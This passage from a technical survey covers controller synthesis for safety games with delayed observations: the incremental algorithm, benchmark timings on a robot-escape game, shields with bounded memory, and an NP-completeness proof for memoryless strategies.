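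The claim is nevertheless true, as a different game shows. The actions are 0 and 1. After the starting round, the game has two stages of δ rounds each. In every round of the first stage, the state shows a bit, 0 or 1, chosen by the environment. In the second stage, the states are blank. The environment may call one test during the game, in either of two ways:

- Just after a bit has appeared, it can require the controller to play that bit exactly δ rounds after the bit appeared.
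- Just after an action in the second stage, it can require the controller to repeat that action exactly δ rounds later.

The controller loses if it fails the test. If the controller passes, or if the environment never calls a test, the controller is safe forever. A test first shows up in the state of the following round, which the controller sees one round after the test is over. The controller must therefore act as if every possible test had been called.

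This forces the controller to play each bit δ rounds after it appeared. When it first sees a blank state, its latent actions are exactly the δ bits. All of them fall in the second stage, so the controller must repeat the whole sequence. The blank states do not show the bits, so it must rely on its memory. There are 2^δ possible sequences, so a machine with fewer than 2^δ memory states would be in the same memory state after two different sequences. It would then play the same actions after both, and the environment could call a test that it fails after at least one of them.

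The graph for this game has only about 5δ controller states, since during a test they need to record only one bit and a countdown. For a delay of 20 rounds, that is about 100 controller states, but the controller needs more than a million memory states. A register of 20 actions can provide this memory. The triangle game is a similar, smaller example. When the controller sees c2, it must play b in case the play is in c3. If the play is actually in c1, it must then play b again.

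Chen and colleagues conclude that any reduction to ordinary safety games must enlarge the graph exponentially. This is true of reductions that, like the queue, make the controller's strategy memoryless, because the graph then has to hold everything the controller remembers.

Strategies also need extra memory in delay games, where one player sees some of the opponent's moves in advance. This lookahead makes it easier to win, but *Finite-state Strategies in Delay Games* (2017) points out that the player must store the moves it has seen but not yet answered. For a lookahead of d moves, the paper's construction multiplies the number of memory states by the number of possible moves to the power d.

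### Delay as a kind of imperfect information

Delayed safety games are a type of game of imperfect information, in which a player cannot see the full state. In *A Lattice Theory for Solving Games of Imperfect Information*, De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin give the example of a controller that heats a water tank using a thermometer that may be wrong by up to one degree. If the thermometer shows 60 degrees, the controller knows only that the current temperature is between 59 and 61. In a delayed safety game, the player is instead uncertain about the current state because it observes each exact state late.

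Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, model such games by dividing the states into groups. In each round, the controller learns only which group the current state belongs to. Its knowledge is the set of all states in which the play could be, given everything it has observed and done. After each action, the controller updates this set in two steps:

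1. It collects every state that the action could lead to from any state in the set.
2. It removes the states that do not match the new observation.

The subset construction builds a new game whose states are these sets. The controller always knows the current set, so the new game has perfect information. In a safety game, an action has to be safe in every state of the set.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the controller can win the original game exactly when it can win the new one. A strategy that is safe for every state in the set is safe in the actual state, because the actual state is always in the set. Conversely, the play could be in any state of the set, so a strategy that wins the original game must be safe in all of them.

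The problem is the number of sets, since a graph with 1,000 states has about 10³⁰¹ subsets. *On the Power of Imperfect Information* (Berwanger and Doyen, 2008) proves that solving safety games with imperfect information is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm needs exponential time for some of them. Safety games with perfect information can be solved in linear time.

Reif (1984), in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*, shows that the hardest games of this kind take time doubly exponential in the space needed to write down one position. The number of positions can already be exponential in that space, so the time is only singly exponential in the size of the whole graph.

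Antichain methods often avoid listing all the sets. If the controller can win knowing only that the play is in some set of states, it can also win knowing that the play is in a given subset of them. An algorithm therefore needs to store only the largest winning sets, which form an antichain because none contains another.

De Wulf and colleagues compute this antichain by working backwards. In each pass, they keep the largest sets of states where the same action is available in every state and leads, after any possible observation, into a set from the previous pass. In their example, the controller must play a in states 1 and 3 and b in state 2. The first pass leaves the set {1, 2, 3}, the second leaves {1, 3} and {2}, and the third leaves {1}, {2} and {3}, which further passes don't change. The controller must therefore always know which of the three states it is in. Its observations can't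 always distinguish states 1 and 2, so it needs memory.

The method is still exponential in the worst case, but De Wulf and colleagues report families of games that it solves in polynomial time and Reif's algorithm solves only in exponential time. *Computing Weakest Strategies for Safety Games of Imperfect Information* (Kuijper and van de Pol, 2009) uses antichains to compute the most permissive strategies for these games.

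A delayed game fits this framework if each state of the new game records the last δ + 1 states of the play and the controller observes only the oldest of them. The controller's knowledge is then the set of paths the play may have taken since the observed state. This set depends only on the observed state and the latent actions, so at most |S| × |A|^δ sets can occur. In the example with 1,000 states, 5 actions and a delay of six rounds, this bound is about 15.6 million. The queue game is the subset construction restricted to the sets that can occur.

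The paths matter because the set of possible current states is not always enough to determine the controller's next decision. Suppose the delay is two rounds and the play may now be in x or y. If the environment chose between them in the older of the two hidden rounds, the controller may learn which it is from the next observation. If the environment chose in the more recent round, the controller must wait a round longer. The controller's next decision may therefore differ between the two cases, even though the set {x, y} is the same. The observed state and the latent actions together distinguish the cases.

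This structure also limits how much memory a delayed game can require. Under a fixed delay, every state becomes visible after δ rounds, so the controller never needs more than |A|^δ memory states, however large the graph is. By contrast, Berwanger and Doyen describe a game in which the controller never finds out where a token is. The token moves around one of several loops whose lengths are different prime numbers. In every round, the controller names a loop, and it loses if the token is in that loop and about to complete it. With loops of lengths 2, 3 and 5, there is a safe choice in each of the first 29 rounds, but the controller must keep count to find it. With ten loops, the graph has 129 positions for the token, but the count goes up to almost 6.5 billion.

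Delays are much harder to handle when they vary with fewer restrictions. In *Games with Delays*, Berwanger and van den Bogaard (2015) describe synthesis with unpredictable signalling delays as virtually unsolvable in general, and look for special cases where players can still reach the same equilibrium outcomes as with instant signals. A safety game with a single controller avoids this difficulty if its messages carry timestamps and arrive within a known number of rounds, because the controller can then treat the delay as constant.

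## Computing the strategy one delay step at a time

Solving a delayed game through the queue game requires building a graph that grows exponentially with the delay. Much of that graph is often useless, because many combinations of state and latent actions are already lost under a shorter delay. Chen and colleagues therefore propose an incremental algorithm that never builds the queue game. It first solves the game without a delay, then adds one round of delay at a time, each time discarding the combinations from which the controller can no longer win.

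### Adding one round of delay

A pair (s; a₁ … a_δ) consists of an observed state s and a list of latent actions, oldest first. The set P_δ(s; a₁ … a_δ) contains the next actions that the maximally permissive strategy for a delay of δ rounds allows in that pair. Without a delay there are no latent actions, and P₀(s) contains the actions that keep the play in the winning region. If s lies outside that region, P₀(s) is empty.

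To get from a delay of δ − 1 rounds to a delay of δ rounds, the algorithm works in three steps:

1. **Intersect.** The controller took a₁ in s, and the environment then moved to some state s′ that the controller has not seen yet. If it had seen s′, its delay would be only δ − 1 rounds, and its safe actions would be those in P_{δ−1}(s′; a₂ … a_δ). Since it has not, it may take only the actions that belong to this set for every possible s′. If s is unsafe or a₁ is unavailable there, the pair gets the empty set.
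2. **Prune.** If the controller takes an action b, its next pair will be (s′; a₂ … a_δ b). If that pair has no action left for some possible s′, the algorithm deletes b. This may leave the earlier pair without actions as well, so the algorithm then checks the pairs that lead there, and it continues until nothing changes.
3. **Find the openings.** A sequence a₁ … a_δ is a valid opening if its pair with the initial state still has an action. If there is no valid opening, the controller cannot win under this delay or any longer one, and the algorithm stops.

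Chen and colleagues split each round into an environment half, which requires the intersection and the pruning, and a controller half, which only adds an action to the list. Cano Córdoba's thesis restates the algorithm in full rounds, as we do here. The formula in the thesis works only if the last action in the list is the oldest one, although the text describes it as the most recent.

### The triangle game, step by step

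In the triangle game, the sets for a delay of zero are P₀(c1) = {a, b}, P₀(c2) = {a} and P₀(c3) = {b}.

For a delay of one round, intersecting these sets gives the same allowed actions as solving the queue game:

| Pair | Possible next observations | Intersection | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (c1; a) | c2 | {a} | a |
| (c1; b) | c3 | {b} | b |
| (c2; a) | c1 or c3 | {a, b} ∩ {b} | b |
| (c2; b) | unsafe | empty | none |
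| (c3; a) | unsafe | empty | none |
| (c3; b) | c1 or c2 | {a, b} ∩ {a} | a |

Pruning changes nothing here. For example, playing b in (c2; a) leads to (c1; b) or (c3; b), and both have an action left. Both a and b are valid openings.

For a delay of two rounds, there are twelve pairs. Four of them start with an action that is immediately unsafe, so they are empty. These are the other eight:

| Pair | Sets for a delay of one round | After intersecting | After pruning |
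|---|---|---|---|
| (c1; a a) | (c2; a): {b} | b | none |
| (c1; a b) | (c2; b): empty | none | none |
| (c1; b a) | (c3; a): empty | none | none |
| (c1; b b) | (c3; b): {a} | a | none |
| (c2; a a) | (c1; a): {a}, (c3; a): empty | none | none |
| (c2; a b) | (c1; b): {b}, (c3; b): {a} | none | none |
| (c3; b a) | (c1; a): {a}, (c2; a): {b} | none | none |
| (c3; b b) | (c1; b): {b}, (c2; b): empty | none | none |

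Two pairs remain after the intersection. In (c1; a a), the controller can still play b, but pruning deletes b because it leads to (c2; a b), which is empty. In (c1; b b), pruning deletes a for the same reason. Nothing is left, so the algorithm reports that the controller loses under a delay of two rounds.

### Why the algorithm has to prune

Without pruning, the algorithm would wrongly report a win here, because the pair (c1; a a) still has the action b after the intersection. Playing a, a and then b is safe but, as we saw earlier, leaves the controller with no safe fourth action. Chen and colleagues call such situations "blind alleys". The intersection shows only that an action is safe in the round in which it takes effect, not that the controller will have another safe action afterwards.

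Pruning is the same backward computation that solves a game without a delay, except that it starts from the empty pairs instead of the unsafe states. It also makes the later steps require less computation, since the algorithm can ignore pairs that are already lost.

The pruned strategy is safe for two reasons. Every action it allows leads only to pairs that also have an allowed action, so the controller never gets stuck. Also, an action allowed under a delay of δ is allowed under a delay of δ − 1, whichever state the controller observes next. By induction down to a delay of zero, the action belongs to P₀ of the actual current state, so the play stays in the winning region.

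### Why it needs the most permissive strategy

The algorithm only removes actions, so an action missing at one delay cannot return at a later step. The algorithm therefore has to start with every action that could be part of a winning strategy.

The triangle game shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose we start from a strategy that always plays a in c1, rather than one that allows both actions. This strategy wins without a delay. For a delay of one round, however, the set for (c2; a) is the intersection of {a} and {b}, which is empty. Pruning then deletes the action in (c1; a), because it leads to (c2; a), and the action in (c3; b), because it may lead there too. Finally, it deletes the action in (c1; b), because it leads to (c3; b). The algorithm would report a loss, although the controller can win under this delay.

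Starting from the maximally permissive strategy prevents this. Suppose some winning strategy for a delay of δ allows an action b in the pair (s; a₁ … a_δ). A controller with a delay of δ − 1 that has just observed s′ could ignore this observation for one round, also play b, and still win. The maximally permissive strategy for δ − 1 therefore allows b whatever s′ is, so b is in the intersection. Pruning doesn't remove b either, because the winning strategy has a next action in every pair that b can lead to.

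The result is therefore again maximally permissive, so the same argument applies to the next delay step. The algorithm finds a winning strategy whenever one exists. Fränzle and colleagues only ask whether a winning strategy exists, so they can restrict themselves to strategies that choose a single action each time. The incremental algorithm needs several options to choose from as the delay grows, so it can't use this restriction.

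### What it costs

Chen and colleagues give the same worst-case bound for their algorithm as for the queue reduction. Converted to full rounds, the running time is at most proportional to

δ × |S_c| × |S_e| × |A|^δ,

where S_c and S_e are the sets of controller and environment states and A is the set of actions. The exponential factor remains because there may be nothing to prune. If every action is safe everywhere, the strategy for a delay of δ needs an entry for every state and every list of δ actions, and these are exactly the controller's states in the queue game.

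In most games worth solving, however, many actions are unsafe. A pair (s; a₁ … a_{δ+1}) can be winnable only if its newest action was allowed in (s; a₁ … a_δ). So the number of winnable pairs at one delay is at most the total number of allowed actions at the previous delay. In the triangle game this total is four without a delay and four with a delay of one round, so at most four of the twelve pairs could be winnable with a delay of two rounds.

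The difference can be large. Suppose that in the earlier example, with 1,000 states and five actions, the controller can safely use two of the actions on average, however long the delay. A delay of six rounds then gives at most 64,000 winnable pairs, compared with 15.6 million combinations of state and queue.

The bound does not quantify the work that pruning saves in general. According to Fränzle and colleagues, Chen and colleagues left the exact complexity of the incremental algorithm open.

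### The robot and the kid

Chen and colleagues test the algorithm on an escape game in which a robot must avoid a child who moves around the same room. The smallest room has 4 × 4 cells, with obstacles at (1, 2) and (3, 0). The robot starts in the corner at (0, 0) and the kid in the opposite corner at (3, 3). In each round, the robot moves first and the kid second:

- The robot stays where it is or takes two steps at right angles, such as up and then right. The order matters, because an obstacle or the kid may block one of the two routes.
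- The kid takes one step up, down, left or right.

The robot loses if it is ever in the same cell as the kid or an obstacle. If it sees the kid without a delay, it can escape forever by circling the obstacle at (1, 2).

The robot always ends up diagonally from where it was, so it can only stand on half of the cells, like a bishop on a chessboard. In the smallest room, the robot can be in 8 cells, the kid can be in 14, and either player can be next to move, which makes 224 states. The same calculation gives 3,024 states for the largest room, which has 7 × 8 cells.

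A delay quickly reduces the robot's options. Suppose the robot is moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and last saw the kid at (1, 3), just above the obstacle. The kid must step left or right. If the robot knew which way the kid had gone, it could safely go the opposite way and up. With a delay of one round it doesn't know, so it has to stay where it is or move down.

In every room, the robot can win under a delay of one round but not two. The table gives running times in seconds for the queue reduction and the incremental algorithm. Both use the same basic solver, which Chen and colleagues wrote in Mathematica. A dash means the program did not finish within an hour of processor time.

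| Room | States | Queue, no delay | Queue, 1 round | Queue, 2 rounds | Incremental, no delay | Incremental, 1 round | Incremental, 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 224 | 0.08 | 11.73 | 1,059.23 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 4 × 5 | 360 | 0.18 | 33.80 | 3,084.58 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 5 × 5 | 598 | 0.46 | 97.10 | – | 0.46 | 1.16 | 1.71 |
| 5 × 6 | 840 | 1.01 | 216.83 | – | 1.00 | 2.40 | 4.30 |
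| 6 × 6 | 1,224 | 2.13 | 511.41 | – | 2.06 | 5.12 | 10.30 |
| 7 × 7 | 2,350 | 7.81 | 2,183.01 | – | 7.71 | 19.04 | 52.47 |
| 7 × 8 | 3,024 | 13.07 | – | – | 13.44 | 32.69 | 108.60 |

With a delay of one round, the incremental algorithm is between 50 and 115 times faster than the queue reduction. With a delay of two rounds, it is more than 4,000 times faster in the two rooms where both algorithms finish. Chen and colleagues ran these tests on an ordinary computer with a 2.5 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory. They did not take separate measurements for networks that reorder or lose messages, because the same strategies work there.

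### How much of the speed-up comes from the algorithm

These factors overstate the advantage of the incremental method, for three reasons.

The basic solver is slow on large graphs. The largest room has 13.5 times as many states as the smallest, but solving it without a delay takes about 160 times as long, so the running time grows roughly with the square of the number of states. This slows the queue reduction most, because its graphs are the largest. A linear-time solver that needed 0.08 seconds for the smallest room would need roughly 0.7 seconds for the queue game with a delay of one round, and 6.5 seconds with two. The incremental algorithm would still be faster, but by a factor of about 3 with a delay of one round and 26 with two.

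The two methods also count actions differently. The queue game treats all nine of the robot's actions as different, so for the 4 × 5 room and a delay of two rounds it has 29,242 states (360 states times 81 queues, plus 82 states for the opening). *Synthesizing Controllers for Safety Games under Delayed Information* (Chen, 2021) provides the code and output of the incremental program, DGame. The output shows that DGame merges actions with the same result, such as up-then-right and right-then-up, which leaves at most five. The queue reduction could also merge these actions, which would cut the number of queues from 81 to at most 25.

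The largest factors come from delays under which the robot loses. DGame stops as soon as the initial state is lost and returns the delay at which this happens. In the 4 × 4 room with a delay of two rounds, its last table has only 25 entries, all empty, while the full queue game has 18,226 states. Chen and colleagues also report that their method saves about 99 per cent of the state space in the escape games, but they measure this at the first delay under which the controller loses.

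Another of the paper's examples avoids this last problem. It has only 14 states and two actions, and the controller won under every delay tested. Within an hour, the queue reduction reached a delay of 11 rounds and the incremental algorithm reached 15. So the incremental algorithm is still better when the controller keeps winning, but it does not avoid the exponential growth.

### Comparison with a symbolic solver

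A stronger competitor is a symbolic solver, which does not list states one by one. *AbsSynthe* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) describes one that takes the game as a circuit whose memory bits encode the state. It stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are compressed representations of Boolean functions. The problem is still EXPTIME-complete in the size of the circuit, but the diagrams often stay small in practice.

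This suits the queue game well. Four bits can encode the robot's nine actions, so each extra round of delay adds only about four memory bits to the circuit, even though it makes the graph nine times larger.

Chen and colleagues compare DGame with SafetySynth, a symbolic solver that won its category in the annual competition for synthesis tools from 2016 to 2018. They could not include AbsSynthe because it does not support the way their translated games set the initial state. The file formats of the competition's own benchmarks make it hard to add a delay, so they instead used a version of the escape game with a stubborn kid, who only moves left or down. This restriction lets the robot survive a delay of two rounds in the two largest rooms. The times are again in seconds, and an asterisk marks delays under which the robot loses.

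| Room | SafetySynth, no delay | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | DGame, no delay | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.07 | 1.24 | 1.80* | | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.18* | |
| 4 × 5 | 1.16 | 1.49 | 2.83* | | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.44* | |
| 5 × 5 | 1.19 | 2.50 | 13.67* | | 0.21 | 0.63 | 1.17* | |
| 5 × 6 | 1.18 | 2.59 | 23.30* | | 0.42 | 1.20 | 2.49* | |
| 6 × 6 | 1.17 | 2.74 | 19.69 | 655.24* | 0.93 | 2.60 | 7.54 | 7.60* |
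| 7 × 7 | 1.23 | 2.48 | 23.01 | 2,224.62* | 3.60 | 10.08 | 31.18 | 32.98* |

Chen and colleagues report that in the 7 × 7 room with a delay of two rounds, SafetySynth takes 23 seconds and their incremental algorithm, DGame, takes 31. This is an exception to their conclusion that the incremental algorithm is always faster for larger delays.

When the robot can win despite the delay, DGame's speed advantage over SafetySynth shrinks as the room grows. With a delay of one round, DGame is ten times faster in the smallest room, about as fast in the 6 × 6 room, and four times slower in the 7 × 7 room. Part of its lead in the small rooms is probably due to fixed overhead, since SafetySynth needs more than a second even for the smallest room without a delay. When the delay prevents the robot from winning, DGame is 86 times faster in the 6 × 6 room and 67 times faster in the 7 × 7 room.

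So the experiments are good evidence that the incremental algorithm is better for finding the longest delay a controller can handle, since this always requires showing that the next delay is too long. It is less clear from them which method is better for computing a strategy for a delay the controller can handle. All the games are small, and most are variants of one design.

However, DGame is at a disadvantage because it stores every state explicitly and runs in Mathematica, which Chen and colleagues chose for the ease of drawing graphs rather than for its speed. It is impressive that such a prototype can keep up with a competition winner.

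### Later implementations

Cano Córdoba and colleagues wrote a new version in C++ for their work on shields and compared it with the original on a larger grid with dead ends. The new version is faster, which they attribute mainly to C++ and only slightly to changes in the algorithm. Its running time still grows exponentially with the delay.

Pruning and symbolic storage address different problems, so combining them is an obvious next step. Chen and colleagues planned to do this with binary decision diagrams or solvers for Boolean formulas, but no such version appears to have been published by late 2026. Larsen and Zimmermann's algorithm for timed games relies on a reduction and does not make finite safety games faster to solve.

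## When memory is shorter than the delay

Full memory is always enough, but a controller often needs less. In the street game, for example, a car that always stops is safe under every delay without remembering any actions. A shorter memory also shrinks the strategy table, which has one entry for each combination of observed state and list of remembered actions. In the earlier example with 1,000 states, five actions and a delay of six rounds, remembering only two actions cuts the table from up to 15.6 million entries to 25,000.

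Cano Córdoba extends the theory of delayed games to memories shorter than the delay. The definition carries over easily, but the algorithm and the theorem that go with it need correcting, and the problem becomes harder.

### Remembering only some of the latent actions

In a game with delay δ and memory μ, a strategy assigns a set of actions to each combination of an observed state and a list of the last μ actions. With a delay of three rounds and a memory of one action, the controller chooses its action for round 10 based on the state in round 7 and its own action in round 9. It has no record of its actions in rounds 7 and 8, which also helped determine the current state.

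The rule also cannot use observations older than the latest one. Otherwise, a controller with a fixed rule could use them to work out actions that are no longer in its memory.

During the opening there is no observed state, so Cano Córdoba puts a blank symbol in its place. If the memory is shorter than the delay, the controller may then be unable to count how many opening rounds have passed. With no memory, it must choose every opening action from the same set.

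### The algorithm for forgotten actions

Cano Córdoba extends the incremental algorithm, which adds one round of delay at a time, to compute these strategies. The algorithm is unchanged until the delay reaches μ, because the controller can remember all its latent actions. After that, the list of remembered actions stops growing, so the controller forgets one more latent action with each further round of delay.

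Let P_{d,μ}(s; a₁ … a_μ) be the set of actions that the algorithm allows under a delay of d rounds when the controller observes s and remembers a₁ to a_μ. For d > μ, the controller no longer knows which action it took in s. The algorithm therefore treats that action as if it could have been any action available there:

P_{d,μ}(s; a₁ … a_μ) = ⋂ P_{d−1,μ}(s′; a₁ … a_μ),

where the intersection runs over every state s′ that the play can reach from s in one round, whatever the controller does. With full memory, the intersection covers only the states that the play can reach after the remembered action. Pruning and the search for an opening follow, as before.

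In the triangle game with a delay of one round and no memory, the play may move from c1 to c2, where only a is safe, or to c3, where only b is safe. No action is safe in both, so the algorithm reports a loss. This is correct, since no memoryless strategy wins there.

Cano Córdoba gives the running time as

O(δ · |S| · |A_env| · |A|^μ),

where S is the set of controller states, A the set of actions, and |A_env| the largest number of moves that the environment has in any one state. Strictly speaking, the steps with forgotten actions need another factor of |A|, because their intersections run over the results of all actions and not just one. Either way, the exponent is now the memory and no longer the delay.

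### A lower bound on memory

Theorem 4.1 of the thesis relates memory to the robustness value of a state, which is the smallest number of rounds in which play can leave the winning region from there. This number assumes the worst behaviour from both players, including the controller. The theorem says that if the computed strategy for delay δ and memory μ allows any action after the controller observes s, then

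robustness value of s ≥ δ − μ + 1.

To prove this, suppose that some path leaves the winning region within δ − μ rounds of s. By the time the controller observes s, it has taken δ actions since the play was at s, and its memory no longer holds the first δ − μ of them. Whatever the memory does hold, the play may have followed that path during those first rounds, in which case the controller can no longer guarantee safety.

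Cano Córdoba applies this to the start of the game to find out how much memory a winning strategy needs. If the initial state has robustness value r, the result is

μ ≥ δ − r + 1.

With r = 3, for instance, a memoryless strategy could win only under delays of up to two rounds. Under a delay of five rounds, a strategy would need to remember at least three actions, plus one more for each further round of delay.

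### Why the bound fails for winning strategies

A game with a single safe state is enough to test this. In that state, action x leads back to the same state and action z leads to an unsafe one. The strategy "always play x" never reaches the unsafe state, so it wins under every delay, and it needs no memory.

The robustness value of the safe state is 1, because z leaves the winning region at once. The bound therefore gives μ ≥ δ, which is full memory. The algorithm also wrongly reports a loss for this game. With a delay of one round and no memory, it considers two possible next states, the safe one, where x is allowed, and the unsafe one, where no action is. It reports a loss because no action is allowed in both. The same happens whenever the memory is shorter than the delay.

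The street game has the same problem. Driving fast in Clear leaves the winning region in one round, so the bound again gives μ ≥ δ, and the algorithm reports a loss for every shorter memory. Yet a car that always stops is safe without remembering its last action, because its strategy never lets it drive fast.

An illustration in the thesis contains the same mistake on a smaller scale. It shows a state s in which the controller may have played a or b. If it played a, b may be unsafe in the next round, and if it played b, a is unsafe. Cano Córdoba concludes that a controller without memory has no winning strategy from s. But a controller that always plays a in s can safely play a again in the next round. Whether it can always play a in s depends on the rest of the graph.

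The proof has a gap where it assumes that the controller had no influence over the forgotten rounds. The controller chose its actions in those rounds by a rule that it still follows, and that rule limits which actions it could have taken, even though it has forgotten which ones it took.

The bound is correct for a controller that cannot rely on its own past choices. Suppose a safety driver takes over a car mid-journey and knows only the last μ actions of the previous driver. The earlier latent actions may have been anything, so the new driver can guarantee safety only if no possible choice of those actions could have taken the car out of the winning region. The intersections describe this situation.

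### Sound but incomplete

Any strategy the algorithm returns is safe. The strategy allows an action only if that action is safe for every possible forgotten action. The action the controller really took is one of these, so the allowed action is safe in the actual current state. The algorithm is sound, meaning that it never returns a losing strategy, but it is not complete, because it can fail to find a winning strategy when one exists.

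Soundness also depends on the pruning step. Cano Córdoba takes this step from Chen and colleagues, who delete the newest remembered action from every entry that leads to an empty one. There is no such action to delete when the controller has no memory, and even when it has some, the next observed state still depends on an action it has forgotten. Safe pruning must therefore keep an entry only if the next entry is also kept for every possible forgotten action.

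This makes the incompleteness much worse. The next entry and all those after it can survive only on the same condition. For μ < δ, the algorithm can therefore report a win only if no sequence of actions could ever take the play out of the winning region, in which case the controller could act at random and still be safe.

An easy partial repair is to first delete every action that leaves the winning region and then run the algorithm. No winning strategy uses these actions, so deleting them doesn't change which strategies win. In the single-state game, only x remains, and the algorithm finds "always play x". In the street game, the car keeps slow and stop in Clear and only stop in Ready. With a delay of one round and no memory, the sets {slow, stop} and {stop} have stop in common, so the algorithm now finds "always stop".

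After the deletion, no path in the reduced graph leaves the winning region, so every robustness value is infinite and Theorem 4.1 no longer requires any memory. The original bound came entirely from actions that a winning controller would never take.

### When there is no maximally permissive strategy

Even the repaired algorithm misses some winning strategies, as the following game shows. The delay is one round, the controller has no memory, and the environment never has a choice.

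| State | x | y | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | P | Q | unsafe | unsafe |
| P | unsafe | unsafe | Done | unsafe |
| Q | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | Done |
| Done | Done | Done | Done | Done |

The controller chooses its first action before observing anything. It chooses its second after observing Start, which gives it no new information. From the third action on, the play is in Done and every action is safe.

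Two memoryless strategies win this game. One opens with x and responds to Start with a, and the other opens with y and responds to Start with b. A maximally permissive memoryless strategy would have to allow both openings and both responses. Without memory, the response cannot depend on the opening, so this strategy would also allow x followed by b, which is unsafe. The game therefore has no maximally permissive memoryless winning strategy.

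The repaired algorithm returns a loss here. After Start, the play may be in P, where only a is safe, or in Q, where only b is safe, so no response is safe in both. The algorithm requires a response that is safe after either opening, but each of the two winning strategies uses only one opening.

The difficulty disappears if the controller remembers one action, because it can then play a after x and b after y. It returns when the delay is longer. Suppose we insert δ − 1 waiting rounds between the first and second choices, and a new action, w, is the only safe one in those rounds. When the controller must choose between a and b, it observes Start, and a memory of one to δ − 1 actions contains only w.

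The completeness proof of Chen and colleagues for full memory uses a step that can fail when a strategy forgets actions. The proof builds the maximally permissive strategy as the union of all winning strategies, so it needs the union of two winning strategies to be winning too. This holds with full memory, provided that each strategy leaves blank the entries it never uses. The observed state and the latent actions then determine everything that matters for the future, so an action that is safe for one strategy is safe for the other in the same entry. With a shorter memory, two strategies can share an entry even though they took different actions before it, and an action that is safe after the first strategy's forgotten actions may be unsafe after the second's.

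### What this means for shields

Ideally, a shield interferes with an agent only when it has to. Cano Córdoba calls a shield minimally correct if it guarantees safety and, for every agent, interferes only where every other correct shield would too. Theorem 3.3 of the thesis states that such a shield exists for delay δ and memory μ if the game has a winning strategy. The construction uses a maximally permissive strategy and assumes that one exists whenever there is a winning strategy. This is justified when μ = δ, but it is an additional assumption for shorter memories, and the game with x and y violates it.

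In that game, no minimally correct shield without memory exists. The agent that plays x and then a and the agent that plays y and then b are each safe on their own, so a minimally correct shield would have to leave both alone. But a shield without memory that does this also allows an agent to play x and then b, so it does not guarantee safety.

When a maximally permissive strategy exists, the theorem also holds for shorter memories. Otherwise, the shield's designer has to choose which safe agents it will obstruct. One shield could require x and a, and another y and b, and neither is less intrusive than the other for all agents. The experiments in the thesis are unaffected because all their shields have full memory.

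### Finding a memoryless strategy is NP-complete

A better algorithm could try different commitments, such as opening only with x, but there may be exponentially many combinations. A short argument shows that deciding whether some memoryless strategy wins under a delay of one round is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem in general unless P = NP.

The proof encodes graph colouring as a safety game. In the 3-colouring problem, we are given a graph and must colour each vertex red, green or blue so that no two neighbours have the same colour. Deciding whether this is possible is a standard NP-complete problem. For any such graph, we build a game in which the actions are the three colours and a dummy colour, grey. Its controller states are:

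- a start state;
- the vertices of the graph;
- a test state T_c for each colour c, including grey;
- a final state called Done, and an unsafe state.

| State | Action | Where the environment can take the play |
|---|---|---|
| Start | any colour | any vertex |
| Vertex v | colour c | any neighbour of v, or T_c |
| T_c | c or grey | unsafe |
| T_c | any other colour | Done |
| Done | any colour | Done |

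A memoryless strategy chooses one colour f(s) for each observed state s, and one more for the opening. (If a winning strategy allows several colours, we can keep just one and it still wins.) Because of the delay, the controller plays f(v) one round after the play was in v. The environment can use the test states to compare the colours of neighbouring vertices.

Suppose first that f is a winning strategy, and let u and v be neighbours. The environment can take the play from Start to u and then to v:

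1. When the play is in v, the controller observes u and plays f(u). The environment responds by moving to the test state for that colour.
2. In the test state, the controller observes v and plays f(v). This is safe only if f(v) differs from f(u) and is not grey.

The same argument with u and v swapped shows that f(u) is not grey either. So f gives any two neighbours different colours from red, green and blue. Vertices without neighbours can have any of these three colours, so the graph is 3-colourable.

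Conversely, suppose the graph has a 3-colouring. The controller plays grey in the opening and after observing Start. After observing a vertex, it plays that vertex's colour, and after any other observation it can play anything. If the environment calls a test at the first vertex, the play moves to T_grey, where only grey is unsafe, and the controller plays the vertex's colour. If the environment calls a test at a later vertex v, which the play reached from u, the play moves to the test state for the colour of u. The controller plays the colour of v, which differs from the colour of u, so it passes every test.

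Grey is needed because the first vertex has no predecessor. If the controller had to play red there, the environment could immediately move to the red test state, and no vertex could then be red.

The game is only slightly larger than the graph, so a fast algorithm for memoryless strategies would also solve 3-colouring quickly. The problem is therefore NP-hard. It is also in NP, because one can check a proposed strategy quickly by following every play it allows and recording only the observed state and the latent action. There are at most |S| × |A| such combinations.

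The same game is easy for a controller that can remember one action, because it can alternate between red and green. In any test state, the fatal colours are grey and the colour it has just played, so it always passes. This works for every graph, including one with four vertices that are all neighbours. That graph has no 3-colouring, so a controller without memory cannot win the corresponding game.

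With a delay of one round, a controller that remembers one action has full memory, and the queue game decides in polynomial time whether it can win. Restricting the controller to less memory therefore makes the designer's task harder. The repaired algorithm above does not help here, because it considers the test states for all the colours at once, finds no colour that is safe in all of them, and reports a loss for every graph.

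The result extends to longer delays. The construction adds δ − 1 waiting rounds, in which only grey is safe, after each round of the colouring game. When the controller chooses its next colour, it observes the previous vertex and remembers only grey, just as it does with a delay of one round. Deciding whether a winning strategy exists is therefore NP-complete for every fixed delay of at least one round and every memory shorter than the delay. Membership in NP requires a fixed delay because the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the delay.

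### Comparison with published results

Several published results show that planning with bounded memory is hard in games with partial information. Raju, Ehlers and Topcu (2020), in *Playing Against Opponents With Limited Memory*, prove that deciding whether a player with partial information has a memoryless winning strategy is NP-complete, including in safety games. They encode a logical formula made up of clauses. The player must assign a truth value to every variable once for each clause, without seeing which clause is being checked. A player with memory could change the values between clauses, but a memoryless player must give the same values each time, so it wins only if one assignment satisfies all the clauses.

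Amoussou-Guenou, Baarir and colleagues (2020), in *On the Encoding and Solving of Partial Information Games*, prove the same for games in which the player has to reach a target. Here the opponent picks a clause, and the player points to a variable, or the negation of a variable, that makes the clause true. The player must then state the variable's value, but a variable and its negation look the same, so a memoryless player has to give the same value for both. (In the printed version, the value 1 wins in both cases. For negated variables, the two outcomes have to be swapped for the proof to work.)

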